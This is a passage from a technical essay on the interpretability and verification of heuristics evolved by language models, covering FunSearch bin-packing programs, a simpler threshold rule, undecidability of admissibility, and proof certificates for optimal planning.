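This gave them a working description of c14. It uses a perfect fit if there is one. Otherwise, it follows WorstFit if that leaves more than about 20 units, and opens a new bin if not. Unlike the description of c12, this one differs noticeably from what the program does. In the example with 60 units in the first position, WorstFit would leave 32 units, but c14 opens a new bin.

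This threshold does not appear in the code, and it makes sense only to a reader who knows the item sizes. According to the slides, 8.4 percent of the items are smaller than 20, so a bin with less space than that will rarely receive another item. The idea is the same as in c12, but nobody could have found it by reading the formula.

Herrmann and Pallez thought of comparing c14 with WorstFit after plotting the formula and thinking through the effect of the last line, so reading the code helped them choose which experiment to run. They found the threshold, and with it the reason for the good results, by observation. Their conclusion that the analysis was no different from what a complete black box would have required slightly overstates this, because it leaves out the help they got from the code.

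### EoH

The third program, EoH, comes from Evolution of Heuristics and targets the same item sizes as c14. Its score depends only on the item and the bin, not on neighbouring bins, but it combines exponentials, a square root and a special case. Herrmann and Pallez judge that a reader could not foresee from this code, either, that it would beat BestFit.

A little algebra reveals more about EoH than about c14. The code multiplies the square root of the leftover space d by 1 − d/b, which equals s/b. The exponential term matters only for very tight fits, and the special case only for items smaller than 25. For an item of size 30, a used bin scores higher than an unused one if the item would leave 0 or 1 units of space, or at least 13. For an item of size 40, the 13 becomes 27. EoH also avoids leaving a middle range of space, and that range widens as items get larger.

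The comments in a heuristic's code can be wrong. A comment in the published code describes the special case as a penalty for large bins, but the line adds 0.5 to their score, which makes EoH more likely to choose them.

### The rule that replaced them

All three programs accept a very tight fit or a roomy one and avoid what lies between. Herrmann and Pallez turned this into a rule with two adjustable thresholds, a and b:

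1. If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, put it in the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider the bins that would have at least about b units left, and choose among them with FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

They tried many pairs of thresholds for each distribution of item sizes and kept the best pair. The table shows how many fewer bins the resulting heuristic uses on average.

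| Item sizes | Best version | Compared with the evolved programs | Compared with BestFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 20 to 100 | FirstFit, a = 5, b = 24 | 0.71% fewer than c12 | 2.71% fewer |
| Weibull | WorstFit, a = 1, b = 21 | 0.12% fewer than c14, 0.15% fewer than EoH | 3.39% fewer |

The margins over the evolved programs are small, and 0.12 percent would hardly matter in practice. More important, a three-step rule does at least as well as they do. Several other pairs of thresholds did almost as well as the best pair. Tuning the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch needed on the order of a million samples from a language model.

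Readers can also make predictions from the description of the rule alone that they cannot make from c14. If every item is much smaller than b, the rule stops filling each bin when about b units are left. With b = 21 and a capacity of 100, it can therefore need up to about 1.27 (100/79) times as many bins as necessary.

Understanding c12 leads to a similar prediction. Its thresholds are fixed numbers of units, so in a bin of capacity 10,000 a leftover between 8 and 21 would be rare, and c12 would behave almost like FirstFit. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) compared five evolved programs with five classical rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets, many with capacities in the thousands or higher. BestFit came first overall. Their program FS1, which has the same code as c12, came second and was close to BestFit on most datasets, as one would expect of a rule that behaves almost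 like FirstFit.

The code of c14, under the name FSW, used the most bins on all 12 datasets and matched the best result on only one instance. EoH was neither the best nor the worst on any dataset. Sim and colleagues conclude that most of the evolved programs do not generalise well. Herrmann and Pallez saw the same weakness when they changed the distributions, though they note that their own rule would also fail with fixed thresholds. Their rule differs in that someone who knows what its thresholds are for can reset them.

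### What the programs contributed

Defenders of FunSearch can point to c12, which Herrmann and Pallez understood by reading its code, and whose two thresholds led them directly to the general rule. They grant that their study resembles the process FunSearch's inventors had in mind, in which the system proposes a program and researchers look for something useful in it. They also concede that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped them. That knowledge makes a search for a better rule much easier to justify.

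That second benefit doesn't depend on readable code, because a neural network that beat BestFit would have provided the same encouragement. The lack of an earlier human rule also doesn't show that the problem was hard. Herrmann and Pallez found no previous research on packing with these distributions and suspect that nobody had considered them important.

The two researchers gave a milder verdict in their slides from July 2025, which call the evolved heuristics "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable" and add that interpretation still needs human expertise. In the paper, revised in 2026, they concluded that c14 is not interpretable at all. Both verdicts fit the evidence, because the slides allow for expert effort after the result is known, while the paper requires that a reader could have predicted the result from the code.

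The evidence is also limited. Two specialists studied three programs, described only the experiments that succeeded, and did not measure how long they would take to understand a real black box for comparison. Still, one good counterexample is enough to show that a few lines of familiar arithmetic can remain obscure to experts.

Mathematical formulas can also be readable but hard to interpret. Herrmann and Pallez say this of a published formula for ordering computing jobs, which is a short sum of logarithms with a fitted coefficient.

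### Choosing the simplest program that works

A search that produces thousands of programs could keep a simple one instead of the highest-scoring one. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, did this with programs that predict a player's next move in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. Their data include 129,087 choices by 411 people, as well as games played by four language models. AlphaEvolve wrote the programs in Python, optimizing both predictive accuracy and a measure of simplicity.

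The measure is Halstead effort, an old estimate from software engineering of the work it takes to understand and write a program. It requires only counting. Operators are symbols and commands such as +, `if` and `return`, and operands are variables and constants. If a program has n₁ distinct operators and n₂ distinct operands, which occur N₁ and N₂ times in total, then

effort = (n₁/2) · (N₂/n₂) · (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(n₁ + n₂).

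Wang and colleagues selected the simplest of the programs whose predictive score on new games was within 0.005 of the best. Many programs predicted almost equally well, so choosing the simplest lowered the score very little. The selected programs were clear enough to compare. The one for people keeps a running count of the opponent's moves, and the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also records which move tends to follow which. Wang and colleagues treat these programs as hypotheses about the players, since a program can predict a player's behaviour without working the way the player does. This caveat does not apply with a heuristic, because the selected program makes the decisions itself.

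The same selection rule would be easy to apply to planning heuristics, for instance by keeping the simplest program that solves nearly as many training tasks as the best one. Whether it would select understandable programs depends on how simplicity is measured, and the packing programs give reason for doubt. By a hand count of the function bodies, c12 has a Halstead effort of about 5,100 and c14 about 4,700. The exact figures depend on what counts as an operator, but the two are roughly equal, even though experts understood one program by reading it and not the other. Symbol counts do not show that five of the eleven branches in c12 never affect a decision, or that a single subtraction in c14 makes a bin's score depend on its neighbour.

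### Simplifying automatically

Another approach is to shorten programs during or after the search. Genetic programming, which creates new formulas by recombining and altering parts of existing ones, has a similar problem. Its formulas tend to accumulate useless parts, an effect known as bloat. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) reviews the usual remedies, which include a penalty for size and a limit on nesting depth. Too much pressure to keep formulas short can remove parts that the search would have needed later.

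FunSearch favours short programs, but that does not guarantee clear ones. For example, c12 still has its five useless branches, and c14 is short but dense.

Tools can also simplify a finished program without changing the values it returns. A tool could merge the three branches of c12 that return 0.98, or replace 1 − d/b with s/b in EoH. Removing the other useless branches from c12 would require information from the surrounding program, namely that an unused bin is always in the list. No rewriting that preserves every value can turn c14 into the three-step rule, because the two make different decisions. Herrmann and Pallez had to propose a simpler rule and test whether it packed as well as c14.

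### Explanations written by language models

If people struggle to read a program, a language model can describe it for them. Many programmers already work this way. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions a co-author, an expert in algorithm design, who routinely pasted evolved programs into ChatGPT and asked it to explain the idea behind them instead of reading the code.

Xu and colleagues built a factory scheduling system in which genetic programming evolves formulas that decide which job goes to which machine, and ChatGPT describes the formulas in plain language. They present these descriptions as a way to make the formulas transparent, and print one example.

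In the example, ChatGPT's explanation of one formula is clearly wrong. It lists slack, the time a job can be delayed before it is late, as an input, but the formula contains neither slack nor the due date. Its inputs are processing and transport times, the length of the queue, the work in the queue and the number of operations remaining. A manager who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect urgent jobs to receive special treatment.

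Another formula in the same output multiplies a term by the queue length minus the queue length, which is always zero, and divides a number by itself. ChatGPT summarises this formula as balancing waiting time, job weight and remaining work, and mentions neither oddity. A simplification tool would have caught both. The example shows that people need to check even a fluent explanation against the code, which is the work the explanation was meant to save them. It is a single output from an older model, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, and current models may make fewer.

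### Showing a program's ancestry

Liang and colleagues built EvoMaestro to display the history of evolved programs. It shows every program from a run as a point in a family tree, coloured by score. Clicking on a program traces its ancestors back to the first version and shows what the language model wrote about its latest change. Users can compare two programs side by side, ask a chat assistant about particular lines, and steer the search by suggesting ideas, merging programs or excluding them.

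This record lets a reader see which change raised the score, which provides some of the algorithmic transparency that language models otherwise lack. For c14, it might have shown how well the program packed before the line about neighbours was added. The stated reasons for each change are less reliable, because the language model writes those too. Liang and colleagues warn that its descriptions may be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their own field.

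Twelve people with experience in algorithm design or optimisation tried both EvoMaestro and an existing interface, on runs of about 50 programs. They rated how well each helped them understand what was going on, and EvoMaestro averaged 6.20 out of 7, against 4.65 for the existing interface. They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. The highest-rated feature was the chat assistant's explanation of code, at 6.42.

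These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. Participants who had a confident but mistaken account of a formula, as in the EvoSpeak example, might also have given high ratings. EvoSpeak includes no user study, Wang and colleagues measure interpretability by Halstead effort, and the EvoMaestro comparison relies on ratings. None of the three projects reports how accurately people can predict what a program will do.

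Such a test would not be hard to design, since the survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* already asked people to predict the output of formulas. A version for packing programs could show participants the code, a few open bins and an item, and ask where the item will go. A harder question, closer to the one Herrmann and Pallez posed, would be whether the program will use fewer bins than BestFit on a given kind of item. Asking the same questions with and without a generated explanation would show whether the explanation improves people's predictions or only their confidence.

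## Why is unrestricted code harder to verify?

A program whose behaviour experts cannot predict is still safe to use if somebody can prove the property that matters. Taking the smaller of 2w + r and an obscure program's output made such a proof very easy, because the proof could ignore the obscure program. Proving a property of the program itself is usually harder than proving one of a weighted sum, and no automatic method can find a proof for every program.

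### The same heuristic, proved twice

Proving that the formula 2w + r is consistent only required adding up how each action changes the two counts. A linear program automates the same arithmetic for potential heuristics.

The Python version computes the same values in a loop that runs once per passenger, so a proof must first establish what the loop computes. The usual tool is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that, after k passengers, `total` equals twice the number of waiting passengers among those k plus the number of riding ones. This is true for k = 0, and each branch keeps it true. When the loop ends, the invariant gives `total` = 2w + r, and the argument about individual actions applies only once this is established.

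This invariant is easy to find because the loop only adds things up. Pereira and colleagues' final Blocksworld program is harder to verify. It searches for cycles in a graph of the misplaced blocks, where an edge runs from one block to another if the first covers the second's target. Whether lifting a block breaks a cycle depends on where the other blocks are, so lifting has no fixed effect on the value. A proof would need a general argument about how cycles appear and disappear.

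Branches also increase the number of cases a proof may have to cover. A function with ten independent yes-or-no tests in a row has up to 1,024 paths. Checking consistency means comparing the heuristic's values before and after an action, so a proof may have to consider more than a million pairs of paths. Most of these pairs may be impossible or very similar, but the proof has to show that they are.

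### Exceptions, time, rounding and order

A proof that the idea behind a program is sound may not cover the code that runs. For example, a heuristic that divides by the number of waiting passengers crashes once everyone is aboard. The hierarchical planning study found that such failures are common in generated code. A heuristic can also be admissible and always terminate, yet take so long per state that the search never finishes.

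Rounding errors are harder to spot. In Python, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them in reverse gives 0.6. If the true cost is 0.6, the first result is an overestimate. Hill climbing could also treat the difference as an improvement and move between two states that should have equal values.

Even without rounding, the order in which a program processes its input can change the heuristic's value. Suppose a program goes through the packages one by one and assigns each to the nearest free truck. A different order can change the assignment and the total. Standard Python may go through a set of strings in a different order on each run, so such a program could give the same state two values. A proof that treats the heuristic h as a function of the state would then not apply.

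Rounding can affect weighted sums too. The usual 64-bit floating-point format cannot store Dold and Helmert's example weight of 10,000,000,000,000,003 and rounds it to 10,000,000,000,000,004. But a weighted sum needs only additions and multiplications, so one can recheck its inequalities with exact fractions. Such an exact check is harder for a program such as EoH, which uses exponentials and a square root.

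### What no procedure can decide

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. A procedure can still answer questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than ten lines.

One might hope that the problem disappears for heuristics that always return a value. It does not, as a construction based on the halting problem shows. Take any program P that needs no input, and define a heuristic h as follows:

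1. Count the objects in the task and call the number n.
2. Run P for at most n steps.
3. If P has not halted, return 0. If it has, return the number of states in the task.

This heuristic always terminates, because the second step has a limit and every task has finitely many states. If P never halts, h is 0 everywhere and therefore admissible. If P halts after k steps, then for each task with at least k objects, h returns the number of states in that task. When every action costs 1, a shortest plan has fewer actions than the task has states, because it never visits a state twice. In these tasks, h therefore overestimates in every state that has a plan.

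In a domain with solvable tasks of unlimited size, h is therefore admissible on every task exactly when P never halts. A procedure that decided admissibility for all programs would also solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

Small changes to h give the same result for other properties. As defined, h has the same value in every state of a task, so it is consistent even when it overestimates. If h instead returned 0 in goal states and, once P has halted, returned the task's total number of states in every other state, it would be consistent exactly when P never halts. For the descending property, h can return the true remaining cost until P halts and 0 afterwards.

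Finding a mistake in a heuristic h is easier than proving that h has none. A computer can work through the tasks of a domain in order of size and compare h with the true cost in every state. If h always terminates and overestimates somewhere, this search eventually finds the error, but if h is admissible, the search never ends.

It follows that every sound proof system whose proofs a computer can check must leave some admissible heuristics without a proof. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether a given heuristic is admissible by searching for a proof and a counterexample at the same time, since it would always find one of them.

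### What remains possible

No single method can verify every program on every task, because the problem is undecidable. For one finite task, however, a computer can calculate the true cost from every state to the goal and compare it with the heuristic's value, however the heuristic is written, provided it terminates. The time this takes grows quickly with the size of the task. In the lift task with 70 billion states, evaluating the heuristic on every state takes 19 hours at a microsecond per state and more than two years at a millisecond.

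A particular program may also have an easy proof, as the Python version of 2w + r does. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira and colleagues rely on this by asking the language model for a machine-checked proof along with the heuristic.

Fixed features do not completely avoid these problems either. Checking whether a potential heuristic is descending and dead-end avoiding on one task is PSPACE-complete, according to earlier research that Pereira and colleagues cite. This makes the check as hard as planning in the worst case.

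Proofs for a whole domain can also depend on undecidable questions, such as whether two of a heuristic's sets of objects can overlap. Abdulaziz and colleagues attribute this undecidability to formulas such as "on = on_G", which compare two relations. Without such formulas, the question is decidable, although deciding it can take exponential time. The Miconic heuristic doesn't need these formulas, but the hand-designed Blocksworld heuristic does. If the proof also depends on assumptions about the domain, which can be arbitrary logical formulas, the decision procedure for sets isn't enough.

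Weighted sums are easier to verify than arbitrary code only for certain questions. It is easy to check whether a weighted sum is consistent on one task when each feature combines at most two facts, but no such general rule exists for arbitrary code.

### Models between the extremes

Other kinds of model lie between weighted sums and unrestricted programs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model by how hard it is for a computer to explain a single answer. All three take yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The first is a linear classifier, which answers yes if a weighted sum reaches a threshold. The second is a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one input at a time and never tests the same input twice on a path. The third is a neural network.

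Suppose a linear classifier has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if 3a + 2b + c ≥ 3. When all three inputs are 1, a = 1 is enough to explain the yes, because the sum is then at least 3 whatever b and c are. Reversing the answer takes at least two changes, such as setting a and b to 0. If a is fixed at 0, only one of the four combinations of b and c gives a yes. The table shows how hard it is in general to find such explanations, minimum changes and counts.

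| Question | Linear classifier | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few changes reverse the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs alone settle the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations give a yes? | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

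The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would probably remain hard even if we could solve any NP problem instantly, and #P is a class of counting problems that researchers believe are even harder.

For a linear classifier, a computer can easily find the fewest input changes that would flip the decision by sorting the inputs by how much they contribute and changing the largest contributors first. For a decision diagram, it can work backwards from the final answers. Neither method works for neural networks, because they can imitate any logical formula. Counting the inputs that lead to a given decision is hard for linear classifiers only when the weights are large numbers, and even then a computer can approximate the count efficiently.

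By this measure, decision diagrams are easier to explain than neural networks on all four questions, and linear classifiers are easier on three. Neither of these simpler models is better than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths, with a limit on the precision of the weights. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

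The study's argument extends to programs, although the study did not cover them. A single `return` statement can contain any logical formula, so even code without loops is at least as hard to explain as the neural networks in the table. When loops are unlimited and tasks can be any size, comparable questions can become undecidable.

These results concern the worst case and explanations of single answers. Interpretability also depends on people, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of it. Worst cases may involve inputs that never occur in practice. *Hard to Explain* (2024) studies the same three kinds of model but focuses on inputs that resemble the data.

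### Testing and repair

When developers can't prove a property, they can still look for failures. Pereira and colleagues search for a counterexample to the direct property with a depth-first search that begins at the start of a training task and follows every successor with a lower value.

If the search finishes without finding a counterexample, it has proved the property for that task. However, the number of decreasing paths can grow exponentially, so the search may not finish within the 30-second limit. If it stops there without finding a counterexample, the property remains unproved for the states it has not reached.

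In a Blocksworld counterexample that led to a repair, block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the two upper blocks have to swap places. The first program counts two actions for each misplaced block, which gives 4. It adds 2 for a blocked target only when the hand is holding a block, so lifting either block raises the value to 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. No other actions are possible, so hill climbing gets stuck. The repaired program detects the cycle from the start and returns 6, so lifting a block lowers the value to 5.

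The same domain shows that a series of successful tests can be misleading. In one published run, the first program passed 5 training tasks before it failed, and later versions passed 16, 17 and 73. The version that passed 73 failed on the next task, in a state with 22 blocks. That state had a value of 38, and all 13 of its successors had a value of 39.

On the 900 test tasks, hill climbing with the repaired heuristics solved 623 on average. With heuristics that the same language model wrote and the researchers selected by score, hill climbing solved 430 and greedy best-first search solved 573. To test whether the counterexamples were responsible, the researchers reran the repair loop but told the model only which task it had failed to solve. Hill climbing then solved 412 tasks, so the counterexamples helped. In Blocksworld, however, hill climbing solved all 90 tasks with the heuristic selected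 by score and an average of 77 with the repaired ones.

In 2,700 test runs, hill climbing got stuck only once, in Floortile. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are "effectively direct" on the test tasks. The result is strong evidence that the heuristics are useful, but it doesn't show that they are direct. About 830 runs ended at the time limit and might have got stuck later. Each successful run also followed only one decreasing path, while directness is a property of all of them.

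### Solvers that search for bad inputs

Random tests can miss rare inputs on which a heuristic does very badly. So in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) used a solver to find such inputs and showed them to a language model. Their system, Robusta, starts from a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The heuristic sends small demands along their shortest paths, then routes the rest optimally. It can do badly when many small demands use up capacity that a few large ones need.

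The solver receives mathematical models of the heuristic and of an optimal method and looks for inputs where their results differ most. Robusta groups these inputs into regions. The language model then writes a separate heuristic for each region, using suggestions based on where the original heuristic and the optimal method chose differently.

The researchers tested the result on a network with 20 nodes, using 1,500 inputs that the language model had not seen. Robusta's largest loss compared with the optimum was 0.5 percent of the original heuristic's largest loss. For programs from FunSearch, it was 14 percent.

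The 0.5 percent is the worst result in a sample, and the loss on other inputs could be larger. The solver had searched for inputs that were bad for the original heuristic, and the new programs may have different weaknesses. Karimi and colleagues report that existing tools cannot analyse the code the language model writes, because the tools need a mathematical model of the code and language models could not reliably produce one.

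*A Performance Verification Methodology for Resource Allocation Heuristics* (Goel, Mikek and colleagues, 2023) presents Virelay, a framework in which a solver can vary the behaviour of the whole system around a heuristic. A developer models the heuristic and the system as a short sequence of alternating steps and states a property, such as that no processor stays overloaded. The solver then searches for any combination of starting conditions and workloads that violates the property. If the violation is unrealistic, the developer adds an assumption and runs the solver again.

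With this method, an undergraduate who already knew the Linux load balancer, which distributes tasks among processors, found two bugs in three weeks. In one of them, an overloaded processor moves tasks to another processor and takes them back soon after. It stays overloaded, and its tasks get less than 60 percent of the running time of any other task.

If the solver finds no violation, the property holds for every input the model allows, which no number of tests can establish. But the result applies to small instances of a hand-written model, not to the roughly 10,000 lines of code. Extending it to longer sequences of steps requires a separate proof by induction. Goel and colleagues provide such proofs for two of their new case studies and assume that the pattern continues in the other two.

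*Should We Balance* (2024) addresses the gap between model and code by applying a verification tool for C to one function of the real load balancer. But Linux changes often, so a proof can quickly become outdated. Evolved heuristics have the same problem, since every new version needs its own proof.

### Statistical bounds

Sampling can also limit how often a heuristic overestimates. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) studied this for neural networks that estimate distances in Rubik's Cube. They trained the networks on pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances in a simplified puzzle that ignores some pieces, and penalised overestimates more heavily than underestimates.

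For the puzzle with only the eight corner pieces, the network overestimated the distance in about 3 of every 10 million states, compared with 2 in 1,000 after ordinary training. The lower rate amounts to about 26 errors across the table's 88 million states, although Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the heuristic as fully admissible. On the other three tables, the rates ranged from 3 in a million to 9 in 100,000. A compressed table of the same size as the corner network had no errors, because each entry stores the lowest distance in a group of states. However, it was less informative, with an average value of 6.84 compared with 8.76 for the network.

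Small overestimates do limited harm. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove that the cost of A*'s solution exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most the largest overestimate along an optimal path, provided A* can return to a state when it finds a lower-cost path to it. This bound also applies to heuristics written as code. In the earlier example with two passengers at the lift's floor, 3w + r overestimates by 1, so the plan can have at most one unnecessary action.

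They also show how well the average of this largest overestimate over sampled starting states predicts its average over new ones. With N samples and n states in total, the possible error is roughly proportional to √(n/N). The guarantee is therefore useful only when N is much larger than n, and with that many samples one could have checked every state instead. Their related bounds for neural networks depend mainly on the size of the network.

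These bounds are demanding because they must cover every heuristic that training might produce. Checking one finished program takes only a fresh random sample. If the program overestimates none of N sampled states, the true share of overestimates is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. A million states from the large lift task would give a limit of 3 in a million, which still allows about 210,000 overestimates among the task's 70 billion states. The estimate also requires the true cost of every sampled state, and it applies only to the distribution from which the sample was drawn. A search tends to visit states with low heuristic values, so its states follow a different distribution from a random sample. A sample from one task also provides no guarantee for a larger one.

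## Is it enough to check the answers instead of the heuristic?

Many users need to know only that the answer they received is right, and don't need a guarantee about the heuristic. For some answers, a short program can verify correctness without running the heuristic.

### Plans and cap sets

A plan validator reads the domain file, the task file and a plan. It starts from the initial state, checks that each action is possible, applies the action's effects and then checks whether the final state meets the goal. Researchers routinely use tools such as VAL and INVAL for this. *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning* (Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson, 2023) also mentions a validator with a machine-checked proof of its correctness.

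Any plan that a correct planner returns will pass this test, whatever heuristic it uses, because the search only applies possible actions and only stops at a goal. A bad heuristic slows the search, so the planner solves fewer tasks, but the plans it does find are still valid.

An independent validator is still useful because generated code runs inside the planner. A Python heuristic that accidentally changes the state it is scoring could corrupt the search, and the validator would catch the resulting error. However, the validator checks plans only against the domain file. The usual Miconic encoding allows a passenger who has already arrived to board again, so the validator would accept a plan in which this happens.

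Cap sets are as easy to check as plans. Any two points in the grid determine the third point on their line, so a checker can go through all pairs and confirm that the third point is not in the set. For FunSearch's 512 points in eight dimensions, that means checking 130,816 pairs, which takes a computer well under a second. Nobody has to trust the program that found the points or the language model that wrote it. The check doesn't show that 512 is the maximum, but FunSearch's result doesn't depend on that.

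### What a valid plan leaves open

In the lift task with one passenger, the lift could first make an empty trip to floor 4. A validator would accept this plan, even though it has five actions instead of four. A* rules out such detours if its heuristic is admissible, so we can check that a plan is valid without examining the heuristic, but the claim that it is the shortest depends on the heuristic.

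A claim that no plan exists can also depend on the heuristic. Some heuristics, including one of Gestrin and Seipp's evolved programs, label states as dead ends, and a search may discard those states. If a label is wrong, the planner could report that a solvable task has no solution. If the search runs out of time, it produces no answer to check.

Checking the answer is not enough in online bin packing, because the number of bins can only be judged at the end, when the items can no longer be moved. If the items add up to 4,000 units and each bin holds 100, any packing needs at least 40 bins, so a total of 41 is close to the best possible. A total of 50 may mean that the rule did badly. If all the items were known in advance, one could then discard the packing and try BestFit instead. A checker can also confirm after every item that no bin is overfull, but all the evolved programs pass that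 test, even c14 on the datasets where it packs badly.

### Certificates

Solvers for logical formulas have a similar problem. An assignment that makes a formula true is easy to check, but a report that none exists is not. The usual remedy is a certifying algorithm, which outputs its answer with a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the competition for such solvers has required these proofs for about a decade.

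In planning, a set of states can certify that no plan exists if it contains the start state, it contains no goal state, and no action leads out of it. For example, suppose the worker in Spanner has walked past a needed spanner. The set could contain every state with more loose nuts than usable spanners, counting those the worker carries and those not yet behind the worker. Walking and picking up spanners never increase the number of usable spanners, and tightening a nut removes one loose nut and one usable spanner, so the shortage remains. A goal state has no loose nuts and therefore no shortage, so it is outside the set.

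*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to costs. To show that no plan costs less than B, the certificate describes a set of pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. The set must contain the start state at cost 0 and no goal state at a cost below B. If it contains a state at some cost, it must also contain every successor at that cost plus the cost of the action, as long as the total is below B. Every plan therefore starts in the set and stays there while its cost is below B, so it cannot reach a goal for less than B. If B is large enough, the same kind of certificate shows that no plan exists.

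The certificate is written in pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities with whole-number coefficients over variables that are 0 or 1. The variables stand for facts and for the binary digits of the cost, so "the cost is at least 2" becomes c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ ≥ 2. A proof derives new constraints from old ones by a few fixed rules, such as adding two constraints, or dividing one by a number and rounding up, which turns 2x + 2y ≥ 1 into x + y ≥ 1. An existing checker, VeriPB, can verify each step.

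### What A* writes down

The truck task is small enough to show a whole certificate. The truck and the package start at A and must end at B, and the three-step plan is to load, drive and unload. Suppose A* uses a pattern database that ignores the truck's location. Its table gives a distance of 2 for a package at A, 1 for a package in the truck and 0 for a package at B.

| Truck | Package | Cost so far | Heuristic | Sum | What A* does |
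|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 2 | 2 | expands it |
| A | in truck | 1 | 1 | 2 | expands it |
| B | in truck | 2 | 1 | 3 | expands it |
| B | B | 3 | 0 | 3 | stops at the goal |
| B | A | 1 | 2 | 3 | leaves it unexpanded |

A* records that the set includes each of the first four states, paired with its cost or any higher cost. For these states, the proof covers each action separately. From the start, for instance, loading leads to the second row and driving leads to the last row.

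A* did not search beyond the last row, so that part of the proof has to come from the heuristic. The pattern database adds a set of pairs: the package at A with a cost of at least 1, in the truck with at least 2, and at B with at least 3. This set contains the last row. Each step that brings the package closer costs 1 and raises the required cost by 1, so no action leads out of the set. The set contains the goal only at a cost of 3 or more. Together, the two parts prove that 3 is the lowest possible cost.

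B isn't known during the search, so the planner writes placeholders and fills them in once it has a plan. The verifier then receives the original task, the cost of the validated plan and the certificate. It builds its own constraints for the task and checks the three proofs without running A* or the heuristic. If the heuristic overestimates and A* returns a suboptimal plan, no valid certificate exists for that plan's cost, so the verifier cannot accept one.

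### Why arbitrary code supplies no argument

For each state that A* evaluates, the heuristic must describe a set of states paired with costs so far. The set must include the evaluated state with every cost that, added to the heuristic's estimate, is at least B. The heuristic must also supply a proof that no action leads out of the set and that the set contains no goal with a cost below B. A pattern database can use the same set for every state, so it needs only one new line of proof per state and proves the rest once. Dold and colleagues also cover hᵐᵃˣ, an established heuristic that assumes that facts never become false and that a group of facts costs only as much as its highest-cost member. This heuristic needs a new set for each state, but it has already calculated the numbers that define the set.

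If a Python function had returned the 2 in the last row, the estimate would be the same, but the planner would have no set or proof to go with it. A log of the lines the function executed would show how it computed 2, but wouldn't prove that every plan from that state costs at least 2, as the certificate must.

The planner can avoid this problem by ignoring the code's estimates in the certificate and expanding every state it can reach for less than B, but then it loses the savings the heuristic was meant to provide. It can also use the code to find a plan and a pattern database to prove that the plan is optimal, since the certificate doesn't depend on how the planner found the plan. This requires a second search, which may be much harder than the first.

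A third way is to build the program from parts with known arguments. Meneguzzi and colleagues asked their language models for programs that return the maximum of several lower bounds. If each bound has an argument, the certificate can use the one for whichever bound was highest in each state. The program can also return the smaller of 2w + r and an obscure program's output, because the argument for 2w + r covers every lower estimate.

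Weighted sums fit this format well. With the truck weights from the linear program, the condition "cost so far plus heuristic value is at least 3" is a single pseudo-Boolean constraint:

cost + t(A) + 2 · p(A) + p(in) ≥ 3

Here each symbol after the cost is 1 if its fact is true and 0 otherwise. The condition holds at the start, where the heuristic value is 3. Because the heuristic is consistent, no action can break the condition, and at the goal it reduces to cost ≥ 3. This one inequality can replace the whole table if the certificate adds that the truck and the package are each in exactly one place. Dold and colleagues don't work out this case, but they expect their format to handle cost partitioning, which divides action costs among several heuristics and is the method from which potential heuristics developed.

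### What certificates cost

Dold and colleagues argue that writing the certificate slows A* down by at most a constant factor, provided that writing the heuristic's part of it also adds at most a constant factor. They report no experiments, so the size of that factor is unknown. Mugdan and colleagues tested an earlier certificate format on 1,827 planning competition tasks, giving the planner 30 minutes per task and the verifier four hours.

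| Number of tasks | Without a heuristic | With hᵐᵃˣ |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without certificates | 700 | 793 |
| Solved with a certificate | 620 | 652 |
| Certificate verified | 607 | 558 |

Writing certificates made the planner about ten times slower on average. The verifier found no errors, and tasks were lost only to time or memory limits. With hᵐᵃˣ, the planner solved 93 more tasks than without a heuristic but produced 49 fewer verified answers. Mugdan and colleagues explain that search without a heuristic has no estimates to justify, whereas hᵐᵃˣ requires a separate proof for every state it let the search avoid expanding. So a heuristic that guides the search well can still be a poor choice if every answer needs a certificate.

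The researchers also tried to reuse certificates designed for unsolvable tasks, by adding a cost limit just below the cost of the plan and proving that no plan stays within it. This can require far more search. In a task with 20 lights and a switch for each, A* with a perfect heuristic expands 20 states to find the plan, but adding the limit raises this to over a million because the heuristic they used ignores the limit.

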